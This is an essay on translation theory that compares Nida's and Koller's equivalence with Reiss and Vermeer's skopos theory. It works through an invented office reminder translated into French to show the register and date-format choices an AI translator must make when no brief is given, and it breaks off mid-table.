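# Skopos Theory, Equivalence and the Defaults of an AI Translator

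## The choices a translation forces, and the brief that settles them

Scholars call the text a translator starts from the source text, and the text the translator produces the target text. They have never agreed on what the target text must keep from the source text, and the dispute is much older than the academic field of translation studies. In *Skopos and (Un)certainty*, the German translation scholar Christiane Nord (2016) lists Cicero, Jerome, Luther and Schleiermacher among the writers who divided translations into those that lean towards the source text and those that lean towards the new readers. By her account, each of them then declared one of the two kinds to be translation in the strict sense.

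The dispute has recently become a practical issue for software. People paste text into AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and ask for a translation, often without saying what it is for. The translation will keep some features of the original and drop others. A short office message shows why no translator, human or machine, can avoid this.

### One message and what is in it

Suppose that someone called Sam has written the following (invented) message, and that it has to go into French:

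> Hi Alex, a gentle reminder that your form is due by 5 pm on 07/08. No form, no badge, I'm afraid! Sam

It has at least these properties:

- the facts: Alex owes a form, there is a deadline, and without the form Alex gets no badge
- a date in figures, which could be 7 August or 8 July
- the word "your", which gives no hint of how well Sam knows Alex
- two softening phrases, "a gentle reminder" and "I'm afraid", with an exclamation mark to help them along
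- "No form, no badge": four words, no verb, two matching halves
- a layout in one block, with the greeting run into the first sentence and a bare first name at the end

Facts are the easy part of a translation. In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson argued that speakers of any language can convey any piece of information, if necessary by borrowing a word or using a longer description. For example, the Chukchi of north-eastern Siberia, whose written language was then new, called chalk "writing soap" and a watch "hammering heart".

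Jakobson held that languages differ far more in what they require people to express than in what they allow, and the requirements cause trouble for translators. In his example, a translator putting "I hired a worker" into Russian has to decide whether the hiring was completed and whether the worker was a man or a woman, because Russian verbs and nouns mark both. An English speaker asked about the worker's sex may find the question irrelevant or indiscreet. The Russian sentence also loses some of what the English expressed, such as the difference between "a worker" and "the worker". The translator has therefore added and lost information without making a mistake.

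The same thing happens with "your" in Sam's message. French has two words for "you" when speaking to one person. *Tu* is for friends, family and close colleagues, and *vous* is for strangers, superiors and formal business. The choice is a matter of register, the level of formality and the social relation that wording expresses. English has register too, and "Hi Alex" suggests an informal one, but plenty of English speakers write it to people they have never met. The French translator has to choose between *ton formulaire* and *votre formulaire*, and can't tell from Sam's wording which is right.

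The translator could avoid the choice by writing *formulaire à rendre*, "form to be handed in", which addresses Alex as neither. Jakobson mentions similar solutions. An English sentence about someone's "brothers", translated into a language with a special form for exactly two, can become "either two or more than two brothers". But the French phrase drops "your" and makes Sam's friendly line sound like a public notice.

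"I'm afraid" brings a similar difficulty. The phrase is a small apology here, and the natural French would be *désolé* if Sam is a man and *désolée* if Sam is a woman, but the name could be either. *Hélas* ("alas") or *malheureusement* ("unfortunately") avoids the problem but shifts the tone slightly. The usual French for "gentle reminder" is *petit rappel* ("little reminder"), which keeps the softening but not the idea of gentleness.

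The date is also ambiguous. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, warns that people can read an all-number date such as 01/05/22 as either 5 January or 1 May. GNU's *ISO 8601*, a manual page for the Calc program, explains that 10/11/2012 is 11 October in the United States and 10 November in Europe. A French reader will therefore take 07/08 as 7 August. If Sam is an American who meant 8 July, Alex will turn up with the form thirty days late.

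Copying the figures is not the cautious choice it appears to be, because it hides the ambiguity from the French reader. The date in the English message has two possible readings, at least for anyone who doesn't know where Sam works, but a French reader would naturally read the same figures only one way. To preserve the ambiguity, a translator has to write something new, such as a note that Sam may mean either day, which would be very unexpected in a two-line reminder.

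### Two French versions

Here is one acceptable translation, on the assumption that Sam writes dates as Europeans do:

> Salut Alex, petit rappel : ton formulaire est à rendre le 07/08 à 17 h au plus tard. Pas de formulaire, pas de badge, hélas ! Sam

In English, roughly: "Hi Alex, little reminder: your form is to be handed in on 07/08 at 5 pm at the latest. No form, no badge, alas!" And here is another, on the same assumption:

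> Bonjour Alex,
>
> Je me permets de vous rappeler que votre formulaire est à rendre au plus tard le 7 août à 17 h. Sans ce formulaire, il ne sera malheureusement pas possible de vous remettre un badge.
>
> Bien cordialement,
>
> Sam

This means "Allow me to remind you that your form is to be handed in by 5 pm on 7 August at the latest. Without this form it will unfortunately not be possible to give you a badge. Kind regards."

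A French speaker would accept either as a translation, though they have little in common beyond the facts. The *Salut* version keeps the brevity, the single block, the figures and the matching halves of "No form, no badge", which French happens to allow. It also implies that Sam and Alex call each other *tu*, which is a blunder if Alex is a stranger. The *Bonjour* version is safe with a stranger and leaves no doubt about the day. But it is nearly twice as long as the original, spreads over four paragraphs, adds a closing formula that Sam didn't write and loses all the lightness.

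A translator also can't simply take the best of each, because the choices affect one another. *Salut* next to *vous* sounds odd. *Pas de formulaire, pas de badge* sounds cheerful between colleagues but rather curt in a formal letter, so a translator who has chosen *vous* has a reason to drop the clipped wording too.

Professional translators with a whole book in front of them face the same problem. Nord compares two 1989 translations of *Les enfants de Jocaste*, a critique of Freud by the French author Christiane Olivier. Olivier mocks the French expression *tomber enceinte*, literally "to fall pregnant", as though pregnancy were an accident that trips a woman up. George Craig's English version says that the woman "gets" pregnant, which reads naturally but loses the image of falling. (British English does have "fall pregnant", which would have kept the joke, though Nord doesn't mention it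 either.) Siegfried Reinke's German version still discusses a phrase, but the passage no longer makes sense. He made up an expression, *gerät in Umstände*, and quoted the French in a footnote without translating it. His next sentence assures German readers that they know the expression, which they can't, since he had just coined it.

A shorter text gives a translator less context, and Jakobson observed that the richer the context of a message, the smaller the loss in translating it. A translator who had the last ten emails between Sam and Alex would know whether they call each other *tu*, and perhaps whether Sam writes the day or the month first in dates. With only these 22 words, the translator has to guess both.

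### What a brief does

Sam could end the guessing by saying what the French text is for. A brief is what the person ordering a translation says about its purpose, its readers and its conditions. Nord says a brief conveys, openly or by implication, the intended audience, the medium, when and where people will read the text, and what the text should do for them. From this, she explains, the translator works out a profile of the target text, checks whether the source text offers enough material for it, chooses a strategy, and compares the finished translation with the brief.

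A sentence or two about its purpose can settle how to translate Sam's message. If Sam says, "Alex and I share an office in Lyon, this is for our chat", the *Salut* version works. If Sam says that Alex is an outside contractor and the reminder will go out on headed paper, the translator will send the *Bonjour* version. If Alex misses the deadline and a lawyer in the resulting dispute wants a French-speaking judge to see exactly what Sam wrote, neither version will do. The judge needs the figures as written and a note that they can be read two ways, since that ambiguity is now the most important thing in the message. The judge would probably also want to know that the English "your" is neither familiar nor formal.

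A brief doesn't settle every choice. Sam is unlikely to say anything that decides between *petit rappel* and *pour rappel* ("as a reminder"). Nord accepts that some doubts remain after every higher-level decision, and lets the translator resolve the last of them by the immediate context or, failing that, by personal taste.

More often, there is hardly any brief at all. Nord's typical example is "Can you please translate this text, I need it tomorrow!", which gives the translator only a deadline. She remembers newly qualified translators meeting clients who wanted "just a translation". She doesn't much blame the clients, who are seldom experts and can't be expected to know what information a translator needs.

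An unmentioned property is a feature of the source text, such as its tone, layout or ambiguity, that the person asking has not mentioned. A default is the choice a translator makes when the request does not settle it. If Sam asks only for "this in French", then the register, date format, softening phrases, clipped wording and layout are all unmentioned properties, and the translator will apply a default to each, knowingly or not. Leaving something unchanged, such as the figures 07/08, is also a default.

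The bare request is the natural one to type to an AI system. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues counted 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. They classed about a quarter of usage as writing, and translation was the third most frequent of the five kinds of writing request. It is harder to establish how many of those users say what the translation is for. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Merx, Vylomova and Cohn remark that in practice users may not write briefs, and that a translation system often gets a sentence and, at best, the text around it.

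They also give an example of a default at work. The English sentence "I am glad that you agree" came from a sarcastic chat between two women who are friends. A language model that had no information about the chat translated it as *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*, with the formal *vous* and a bracketed letter to cover a speaker of either sex. When the prompt described the chat, the output was *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement* (roughly "Oh, great that you agree, in the end"), with the informal *tu*. The first translation is grammatical but unsuitable for a message to a friend. The prompt that gave no purpose also told the model to "Give only the translation, no extra commentary", so the model could not have added a note on the choice or asked the user a question without breaking its instructions.

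The companies that run these services have begun to collect parts of a brief. OpenAI's translation page, ChatGPT Translate, has preset buttons that, according to Slator's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate*, make a translation more fluent or more formal for business, or adapt it for academics or for a child. Without them, according to the technology site TechSpot, a user who types "translate this" and names a language gets a plain translation. Matt Sheets (2026), a product manager at Google, announced that Google Translate would offer alternative renderings with tips on when to use each. A tone button would probably decide between *tu* and *vous* for Sam, but it would not help with the date.

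The theories disagree about what should set the default for an unmentioned property. Equivalence theorists, the best known of whom is the American linguist and Bible scholar Eugene Nida, base it on the source text and ask for a target text of equal value in some stated respect. The German scholars Hans Vermeer and Katharina Reiss, who founded skopos theory (*skopos* is Greek for aim), base it on the purpose of the target text. Nord and others limit that purpose by what the translator owes the author and the readers, or by what readers expect of anything called a translation. An AI translator given Sam's message and the words "translate this" has a source text but no stated purpose, and must decide which of the message's properties to keep.

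## Equivalence: keeping the message as close as possible

*Functional equivalence* (Felber, 2023) quotes Eugene Nida's account of how he came to translation. The American Bible Society asked him to find out why people so seldom read many of its Scriptures and so often misunderstood them. Nida had trained as a linguist and anthropologist, and he never published a Bible translation himself. He gave translators a theory, which became the best-known account of what a target text should keep.

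Nida begins *Principles of Correspondence* (1964) by arguing that no translation can be fully exact, because no two languages match in what their words mean or in how they arrange them. He quotes Constance West's comparison of translation to a debt, which the translator must pay "not with the same money, but the same sum". Equivalence in this sense means equal value. Unlike currencies, words have no published exchange rates, so anyone who holds this view has to explain what makes a translation equal in value to the original.

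### Formal and dynamic equivalence

A translator who aims at formal equivalence keeps as close as possible to the form and content of the message. The translator renders nouns as nouns and verbs as verbs, keeps sentences whole, and preserves punctuation and paragraph breaks. Using the same word for a key term every time suits a reader of Plato who wants to see how he builds a system out of a few words. Idioms are translated more or less literally. Nida calls the purest example of this approach a gloss translation. His example is a medieval French text translated into English for students who want to study early French literature without learning the language. He expects such a translation to need numerous footnotes.

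A translator aiming for dynamic equivalence tries to give the new readers substantially the same relation to the message as the original readers had. The translation should sound so natural that someone who knows both languages and cultures well could say, "That is just the way we would say it." Nida also defines dynamic equivalence as "the closest natural equivalent to the source-language message". He explains that "equivalent" refers to the source text, "natural" refers to the new language, and "closest" connects the two.

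A translator who aims for naturalness may depart far from the original wording. Where readers have never seen snow, "white as snow" may become "white as egret feathers". Shilluk speakers in Sudan describe repentance as spitting on the ground in front of someone, from the custom of the two sides in a trial spitting to show that the matter is closed. Nida says a translator into Shilluk will obviously use that idiom.

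He doesn't give the translator a free hand, though. A dynamic translation must clearly reflect the meaning and intent of the source text, and the author's sarcasm, irony or whimsy must come through. Nida also complains about translators who try so hard to be unambiguous that a simple message ends up sounding like a legal document. (The long French version of Sam's reminder, with its *il ne sera malheureusement pas possible*, is well on the way there.)

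Nida treats formal and dynamic equivalence as the ends of a scale, with many acceptable grades in between. He says formal translations are often perfectly valid for certain messages and readers, but he favors dynamic equivalence. When a translator cannot find a good compromise between meaning and style, Nida puts meaning first.

### Where purpose comes in

Nida attributes most differences between translations to three factors: the nature of the message, the purposes of the author and "by proxy" of the translator, and the audience.

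Messages differ in how much their form matters. In the Sermon on the Mount the content matters far more than the style, but some Old Testament poems are acrostics, and their pattern matters too. Audiences differ in how much they can understand, and Nida distinguishes children, people who have just learned to read, ordinary literate adults and specialists. Audiences also differ in what they want, so someone reading for pleasure needs a different text from someone assembling a complicated machine.

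People can use the same text for different purposes. A storyteller among the San Blas people wants only to amuse his listeners, but an ethnographer who translates the story may want to show how the San Blas think, and will translate it differently. A translator who wants people to act on a text will insist on wording that nobody could misunderstand. Nida says the translator's purposes are the main ones to consider when explaining why a translation turned out as it did.

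Purpose already had a limited place in equivalence theory twenty years before Reiss and Vermeer published their joint book in 1984. Nida normally expects the translator's purposes to resemble the author's, or at least to be compatible with them. He quotes with approval Leonard Forster's definition of a good translation as one that fulfils the same purpose in the new language as the original did in the old. In Nida's theory, purpose helps a translator decide how formal or how dynamic to be, but it doesn't justify abandoning the message.

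Nida also writes about the translator's purposes but not a client's, probably because a Bible translator working with a particular people knows who the readers are and why they should have the text. He did not need a rule for translators who receive a text from a stranger with no explanation.

### The holy kiss

Nida's most famous example is Romans 16:16, where Paul tells the Christians of Rome to greet one another "with a holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the phrase and adds a footnote saying that this was a customary greeting in New Testament times. J. B. Phillips, in his modern English New Testament, wrote "give one another a hearty handshake all around". Nida thought Phillips had translated the phrase "quite naturally".

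The reasoning is roughly that for Paul's first readers the kiss was an ordinary greeting, and the instruction told them to greet each other warmly in the usual way. English readers in the 1950s didn't greet the congregation with kisses, so the literal words would suggest something intimate or eccentric. A handshake is physical, friendly and normal, and readers could offer one the same morning.

The example illustrates the idea well, but I doubt that "hearty" meets Nida's own definition. English greeting customs explain why Phillips replaced the kiss, but not why he dropped "holy", a word his readers knew. Nida's definition requires the *closest* natural equivalent, and a greeting that kept something religious would have been closer.

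A more common complaint is that readers of the handshake version never learn that the original had a kiss. Munday (2016), in *Introducing Translation Studies*, calls the example notorious, though he adds that such adaptation is far from unusual and cites an Arabic translation of Harry Potter in which a girl's kiss on Harry's cheek becomes a wave and a goodbye. He also reports Edwin Gentzler's much harsher charge that Nida designed dynamic equivalence to convert people of every culture to the ideas of Protestant Christianity. Some religious critics instead object that nobody may alter the word of God for the sake of naturalness.

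Felber gives a less famous example that I find more troubling, because the change is harder to see. In Mark 1:4 John the Baptist preaches, literally, "a baptism of repentance for remission of sins". Nida and his colleague Robert Bratcher pointed out that all four nouns describe things that people (or God) do, and that many languages prefer verbs for these. So in Bratcher's 1966 Good News Bible, John tells people to turn away from their sins and be baptized, and God will forgive them. The Greek verse has 13 words and this version has 30. It is far clearer, but it also puts repentance, baptism and forgiveness in an order, and Felber argues that the chain of nouns left them simultaneous. In making the verse clearer, the translator has added his own theology, and a reader of the English can't tell. Felber has a theological stake in literal translation, but the point about the grammar doesn't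 depend on it.

Nida had part of an answer. He didn't think a translator could or should make everything familiar. Pharisees, Solomon's temple and the Lamb of God will stay foreign in any language. In many parts of West Africa, people carefully clear a chief's path, so to readers there the disciples who spread branches in front of Jesus seem to insult him. Nida keeps the branches and adds a footnote. The footnote works when the translator knows something has changed and thinks it worth mentioning. It helps less with Mark 1:4, where a translator may believe the order was already in the Greek.

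### Judging a translation, and whether anyone can

In *Criteria to be Used in Judging Translations* (1964), a few pages of the same book, Nida explains three criteria for comparing translations.

The first is the efficiency of the communication: how much readers take in for how little effort. Translations usually fail by overloading people.

Nida's next criterion is comprehension of intent, which replaces "accuracy" and "fidelity". He argues that accuracy means nothing apart from what the intended readers understand, so a translation can be accurate for one group and inaccurate for another. For example, an exact copy of the "07/08" in Sam's deadline may give Alex the wrong day.

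The last criterion is equivalence of response. Readers of a formal translation should understand why the original readers responded as they did, and readers of a dynamic translation should respond in a corresponding way within their own culture.

Nida thinks excessively literal translations are a more common failure than bad dynamic ones, because translators who depart from the text usually do so knowingly. Excessively literal translations are also more ruinous, because hardly anybody will use them. But he thinks a bad dynamic translation may be more dangerous if the translator is good at hiding a slant.

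Critics have attacked the criterion of response more than any other part of the theory. Munday cites Raymond van den Broeck and Robert Larose, who considered equivalent effect impossible. How would anyone measure the effect, and on whom? How could a text have the same effect in two different cultures and periods?

Matthew Arnold raised this objection before the theory existed. In his 1861 lectures on Homer, he advised translators not to try to affect English readers as Homer had affected the Greeks, because nobody can tell how Homer affected the Greeks. Nida quotes Arnold as holding the opposite view. A critic on the website Bible Research traced the mistake to a secondary source, whose wording distorts a view that Arnold described in order to reject it. Arnold proposed asking scholars who know Greek and have a feeling for poetry whether the translation affects them as the original does,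 which at least compares two effects on the same living person.

Felber adds that the biblical prophets' first audiences often refused to believe them, a response that a translator presumably shouldn't try to reproduce. Nida himself admitted that we can't always be sure how the original audience responded or was supposed to respond. Bible translators liked to argue that the New Testament was written in the Greek of the man in the street and should therefore speak to the man in the street today. Nida replied that many of its messages were for the man in the congregation, who already knew words such as *Maranatha*.

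In later work Nida spoke of "functional equivalence" and shifted the emphasis towards understanding. He wanted translators to compare how the original readers understood and appreciated the text with how the new readers do, and he recommended testing translations on people who speak only the new language. According to Felber, Nigel Statham, a former consultant to the United Bible Societies, considers this a different theory, while Nida presented it as the old one under a better name. Translators can test a draft on living readers and correct misunderstandings, but they can't ask the original readers of Romans how they understood it.

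The force of this objection depends on the text. For Homer or Paul, I think it is decisive against any claim to have measured an equivalent effect. It is much weaker for a message written this morning, because the translator lives among people like its readers. Sam's message may never have had an original reader, since Alex is going to read the French. The translator therefore has to imagine the effect the English would have had on an Alex who reads English. But most people who have worked in an English-speaking office can imagine how "a gentle reminder" comes across, and can notice when a French version sounds like a threat. Equivalent effect therefore works tolerably for spotting bad translations, even if nobody can use it to measure how good a translation is.

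### Equivalent in what respect?

Werner Koller, a Swiss scholar who taught in Heidelberg and then in Bergen, thought that the trouble lay in the word "equivalent" itself. To say that a translation must be equivalent to its original says nothing until one adds in what respect. Pym (1997), in *Koller's Äquivalenz*, a review of two editions of Koller's textbook, summarises his answer, which names at least five respects:

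- denotative equivalence, in the things and events that the text is about
- connotative equivalence, in what the choice of words suggests, including its style and register
- text-normative equivalence, in following the conventions for that kind of text, such as a contract or a business letter
- pragmatic equivalence, in suiting the people who will read the translation
- formal equivalence, in rhythm, wordplay and other artistic features, which is much narrower than what Nida meant by the same words

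A translator can rarely achieve every kind of equivalence at once, so Koller asks for a separate ranking for each text. *Äquivalenzrelationen*, a set of course notes by the linguist Beermann (2018), explains that the translator first ranks the values the text needs to keep, then derives from that ranking which kinds of equivalence to demand.

In this scheme, the two French versions of Sam's message differ in how their translators ranked the kinds of equivalence. The translator who wrote the *Salut* version put connotative and formal equivalence near the top, and so kept the cheerful tone and the matching halves of "No form, no badge". The translator who wrote the *Bonjour* version gave priority to the conventions of a formal French letter. Both made the same assumption about the date and, on that assumption, kept the denotative content.

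Koller says very little about how to arrive at the ranking. In his original six-page account, which Pym calls dull and short of examples, he told translators to analyse the source text, apparently for everything they could. Pym also sees no firm reason for having exactly five kinds of equivalence, and he suggests that the purpose of the translation might determine their ranking. That would combine equivalence with skopos theory, and nothing in Koller's scheme seems to rule it out.

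Koller is less vulnerable to Mary Snell-Hornby's 1988 objection that the term "equivalence" creates an illusion of symmetry between languages. She is right that languages aren't symmetrical. In Beermann's notes, the English "control" can be *Steuerung*, *Regelung* or *Regler* in German, while the German *Schraube* covers both "screw" and "bolt". French similarly has both *ton* and *votre* for "your". But Koller placed equivalence between texts in use and left the comparison of language systems to other linguists. A translator can usually choose the right German word for "control" in a particular sentence about a particular machine, even though the word has no single German equivalent. Nida also avoids the illusion, since he begins by denying that languages match.

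The German scholar Juliane House drew a distinction that may help with the ranking, because it depends on what sort of text the translator has. She holds that a target text should match the source text's function, by which she means the use that the text has in a particular situation. To establish it she analyses the subject, the relation between writer and reader, the medium and the genre. Rabadán Álvarez (2022), in *Equivalence*, gives a sales report as an example of what House calls covert translation. Its new readers use it just as the old ones did, as if it were a second original, so the translator can match the function fully. An English comedy full of dialect and local reference calls for overt translation. It remains visibly an English play, and foreign audiences get access to what it did for the English at second hand. (Nord's documentary and instrumental translation divide the field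 in a similar way.)

### Newmark's sliding scale

Peter Newmark, a British teacher of translators, considered attempts to define equivalence a dead end and called the success of equivalent effect "illusory". He still measured a translation by its closeness to the source text, and he had a definite view of how close it should be.

Newmark distinguished two methods, and Munday quotes his definitions. In communicative translation, the translator tries to produce an effect as close as possible to that of the original. In semantic translation, the translator tries to give the exact contextual meaning, as closely as the grammar of the new language allows. For instance, the signs *bissiger Hund* on German gates and *chien méchant* on French ones would be translated semantically as "dog that bites" and "bad dog". Newmark would translate both communicatively, as "beware of the dog".

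Newmark's *Translation as Means or End* (1991) connects the methods with a single rule: the more important the language of a text, the more closely one should translate it. The translator should render a politician's cliché with an equally tired one, because it matters that the politician said it. But if a hack writes that "the ship of State may founder", the translator can simply write that the government may founder. Newmark adds that good writing deserves close translation even when the text is unimportant, provided the translator shares the author's purpose and the readers are of a similar type.

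The two methods also treat mistakes and ambiguities differently. A semantic translator may not improve the text and may point out an error only in a footnote, while a communicative translator may correct wrong facts, tidy the logic and resolve ambiguities. Newmark put the vast majority of texts, including non-personal correspondence, in the communicative group. He insisted that with either method a word-for-word translation is the only valid one wherever it has the equivalent effect, and he saw no excuse for elegant variation.

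The rule depends on what "important" means, and Newmark is not very precise about it. He says that importance depends superficially on the occasion and the client's criteria, but that the values of the text may also impose it. So a brief can affect importance even on his scale, but he denies that it is the only thing that can.

### The case for the source text

Suppose Sam reads no French. The English message is then the only thing Sam and the translator can both examine, because the translator can't see Sam's purpose and Alex hasn't responded yet. If Sam later complains that the French was stiff, they can look at "a gentle reminder" and "I'm afraid" in the English and see that Sam has a point. If the translator worked from a guess about what Sam wanted to achieve, Sam can dispute the guess, but they have no text to check it against.

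I think this is the best argument for equivalence, and it doesn't depend on any claim about measuring responses. Newmark similarly says that the scientific part of judging a translation is checking it against the original by back-translation, which means translating it back into the source language. Someone who can't read the target text has few other ways to check it. Rabadán Álvarez calls equivalence the fundamental criterion for assessing quality.

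Koller's *The concept of equivalence and the object of Translation Studies* (1995) defines a translation as a secondary text that stands in a relation of equivalence to a primary one. Pym has reservations about the details but praises Koller for insisting, partly against the skopos theorists, on some such boundary. Without it, Pym says, people could call any text made from an earlier one a translation. If Sam asks for a translation and gets a friendly French note about badges in general, Sam hasn't received the translation, however well the note works.

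The weakness is that the source text alone doesn't establish which of its properties matter most. Comparing the *Bonjour* version with the English shows that it added "Kind regards" and dropped the joke, but whether that was a fault depends on who Alex is. The source text is useful for finding additions and omissions, but much less useful for choosing between two things that can't both be kept. Sometimes its meaning is unclear, as with 07/08.

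### What each version keeps of Sam's message

A strictly formal translation of the reminder would look something like this:

> Salut Alex, un doux rappel que ton/votre formulaire est dû pour 17 h le 07/08. Pas de formulaire, pas de badge, je le crains ! Sam

It needs notes on "your" and the date, like those for the French-speaking judge. *Un doux rappel* is as unidiomatic in French as "a soft reminder" is in English, and nobody would send this to Alex.

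Dynamic equivalence would take the *Salut* version if Alex and Sam are friends. If they are strangers, the long letter isn't the best that a translator could do by Nida's standard, because the author's lightness is part of what should come through. A closer natural equivalent might be:

> Bonjour Alex, petit rappel : votre formulaire est à rendre le 7 août avant 17 h. Sans formulaire, pas de badge, malheureusement ! Sam

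| French version | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, with notes | The wording, the figures, both readings of the date, the openness of "your" | Naturalness, and most of the friendliness |
| *Salut*, with *ton* | The facts, the tone, the matching halves, the brevity, the layout | The openness of "your" and the second reading of the date |
| Short *Bonjour*, with *votre* | The facts, most of the tone, the brevity, the layout | The openness of "your", the second reading of the date, the exact match of the two halves |
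| Long *Bonjour* letter | The facts and the politeness | The lightness, the brevity, the clipped phrase, the layout, and the same two ambiguities |

Newmark would probably class the message as communicative, since a reminder about a form is not personal expression. But "No form, no badge" is well written, and the word-for-word *Pas de formulaire, pas de badge* works between colleagues, so by his rule a translator has no excuse for writing anything else in that setting. House would call for a covert translation for Alex, who must act on the message, and an overt one for the judge, who needs to see what somebody else received.

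If the translator had only the message and the words "translate this", most of these theorists would want one of the natural versions, which keeps the facts intact and the tone as light as Sam made it, leaves the layout alone and adds nothing. I think that is a sensible default for those properties. But it isn't enough to translate even the first line, because the source text doesn't determine the day or the choice between *ton* and *votre*.

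## Skopos theory: letting the purpose decide

Hans Vermeer would have chosen between *ton* and *votre* by asking what the French text is for. He held that this purpose, the skopos, outranks the source text in every decision a translator makes.

Vermeer gives a short version of the argument in *Skopos and Commission in Translational Action* (1989), which Venuti reprints in *The Translation Studies Reader*. The longer version is his 1984 German book with Katharina Reiss, which Nord translated as *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action* (2014). Vermeer wrote the first half, which covers all translating and interpreting, and Reiss wrote the second, which concentrates on cases where the translation is meant to serve the same function as the original.

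Handbooks usually date the theory to a short 1978 article. According to *A tale of two Skopos theories*, an article in *Target*, Vermeer developed it over more than thirty years, and Soviet scholars, including Lev Sobolev in 1950, had tied the method of translation to its purpose well before him.

### From action to purpose

Vermeer counts a piece of behaviour as an action only if the person could have done something else and could, at least in principle, explain their choice. That explanation can always be stated as an aim. Translating is an action, so every translation has an aim by definition.

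Critics answered that literature often has no aim, and that its translators simply put down what is in the text. Vermeer replied that a rhyme coming into a poet's head is not an action, but writing it down is, because the poet could have let it go. To show that poetry takes more than inspiration, he quoted Goethe, who describes counting out hexameters with his fingers on his lover's back. He added that putting down only what is in the text is also a goal, and probably the one that most literary translators have set themselves.

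Nida or Newmark could accept that every translation has a purpose, and add that the right purpose is usually closeness to the message. To conclude that the purpose should govern the translation, Vermeer needs a further claim about readers, and this is the step an opponent has to dispute. An author usually writes for people in the author's own culture and seldom knows enough about any other. Vermeer remarks that an author who did would write for the new readers directly, in their language. The target text has to work among people the author wasn't thinking of, so its quality depends on how well it suits them.

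The translator learns the purpose from the brief, which Vermeer calls the commission. He expects the client and the translator to negotiate it, since the client may be quite mistaken about how foreign readers will take a text. As the expert, the translator may suggest changes to the commission or refuse it, and decides what role the source text will play.

### The rules and their order

Reiss and Vermeer reduce the general theory to five rules, which they think are probably the only ones that hold in every culture:

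1. The skopos of a target text determines the text.
2. A target text offers information, in one language and culture, about information that somebody has offered in another.
3. Nobody can reliably reverse the process and arrive back at the source text.
4. A target text must be coherent in itself.
5. A target text must be coherent with the source text.

They add that the rules rank in this order. Christina Schäffner's encyclopedia entry *Skopos theory* focuses on the skopos rule, the coherence rule and the fidelity rule (1, 4 and 5 here).

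Reiss and Vermeer write the skopos rule as a formula:

Trl. = f(sk)

"Trl." stands for the translation and "sk" for its skopos, and the f means that the translation depends on the skopos. The formula is not meant for calculation, and Reiss and Vermeer speak of "pseudo-formulas". A second formula, Sk = f(R), means that the skopos depends on the recipients.

The skopos rule permits very different translations of the same text. If the first chapter of Genesis is to work as a magical text, the sound of the words matters more than their meaning. If it is to work as literature, it has to be beautiful by the standards of the new readers, even if it departs from the original wording. For readers who want information, the meaning comes first. Reiss and Vermeer require that a translator be able to justify the purpose, but they also say that the end justifies the means. Nord later tried to limit the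 ethical implications of that phrase.

The coherence rule requires a translation to make sense to its new readers in their own situation. In A. T. Murray's translation of the *Odyssey*, a woman folds a tunic and hangs it "on a peg beside the corded bedstead". This puzzles modern readers, because a folded tunic would fall open on a peg. Reiss and Vermeer explain that she is laying the folded cloth over a rack that sticks out from the bed, much as people hang trousers over the back of a chair. Murray's "peg" is a reasonable word for the Greek one, but the coherence rule permits a translator to write something else that modern readers would understand.

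They count a translation as successful for as long as nobody protests. This is a weak test, because readers who can't see the source text often don't know that they have something to protest about. A French Alex who misreads Sam's date will find the message perfectly coherent, and will protest only a month later, at the door. (Reiss and Vermeer do allow for late protests, such as a review that appears years after the book.)

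The fidelity rule requires agreement between the author's message as the translator received it, the translator's interpretation of it, and the translation written for the new readers. The skopos determines how close that agreement has to be. In Schäffner's summary, the rule requires only that "some relationship" remain between the texts once the translator has satisfied the skopos rule and the coherence rule.

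Reiss and Vermeer give an example of how far a translation's purpose could change its content. A medieval chronicle reports that people saw a comet, took it for an omen of war and tried to secure their belongings. The comet frightened people then, but modern readers would smile at them. A translator who wanted to frighten modern readers could replace the comet with a declaration of war by a foreign power. Reiss and Vermeer say that we are not accustomed to translating like this, "But we could." Their rules don't forbid it. Yet most readers who learned that the original had a comet would feel cheated, and would probably say they hadn't read a translation of the chronicle.

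### Same purpose, changed purpose

Fidelity can rank so low because of the second rule on the list. Reiss and Vermeer regard a text as an offer of information that its author makes with certain readers in mind. The translator is one recipient of this offer and makes a new offer about it to people with different knowledge and expectations. The translator therefore offers "different information in a different way", rather than more or less information than the author. On this view there is little point in adding up what a translation has lost.

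One of their examples is a printed German obituary. If English readers want to see what German obituaries are like, the translator should keep all the elaborate wording. If the purpose is to tell people in Britain that someone has died, the translator should replace the obituary with a notice in the form British readers expect.

Functional constancy means that the target text has the same purpose as the source text. When the purposes differ, Reiss and Vermeer speak of a change of function. The British notice keeps the function of the German one because it also announces a death, while the faithful translation changes it by telling people about German customs. Staying close to the wording can therefore change a text's purpose.

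Reiss and Vermeer argue that a translator often can't preserve a text's function. Spanish readers today don't read *Don Quixote* for the reasons Cervantes' contemporaries did, and the *Iliad* gave Homer's public roughly what television soaps give people now. Vermeer agrees with his colleague Justa Holz-Mänttäri that functional constancy, properly understood, is "the exception rather than the rule". This is persuasive for Homer but much less so for Sam's message, which should remind Alex about a form in French just as it would in English. Many manuals, emails and notices should likewise keep their function in translation.

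A target text is adequate if it fits its skopos, whatever that skopos is. (The Israeli scholar Gideon Toury uses "adequacy" to mean closeness to the source text, which is almost the opposite.) Reiss and Vermeer keep the older term, equivalence, for texts that achieve the same thing in their two cultures. They borrow a comparison from electrical engineering, where two circuits with different wiring are equivalent if they behave the same way from the outside. For example, the sign along German railway tracks reads *Überschreiten der Geleise verboten*, literally "It is forbidden to cross the lines", while an English-speaking railway would put up "Don't cross the lines".

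Equivalence thus becomes a special case of adequacy. A translator has to achieve it when the skopos is functional constancy, but it no longer applies to the text as a whole when the function changes. Older language courses, for example, printed word-for-word translations to help learners see how the foreign sentences fitted together. These translations were barely readable, and nobody would call them equivalent to the originals, but they suited their purpose. An equivalence theorist can only call such a translation poor or make an exception for it.

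### Reiss's text types

According to *Text Typology and Skopos Theory*, Reiss always insisted that there could be no translation without the source text, and her model of the early 1970s took equivalence for granted, allowing a change of function only as an exception. She offered a classification of texts to help translators decide what to keep when the function stays the same.

Munday, in the chapter *Functional Theories of Translation*, explains that she took it from the psychologist Karl Bühler, who held that language represents things, expresses the speaker's attitude and appeals to the hearer. Reiss matched a type of text to each of these functions:

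| Type | Typical text | What the translator should keep | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | An encyclopedia entry on *Tyrannosaurus rex* | The facts and terminology | In plain prose, with explanations where readers need them |
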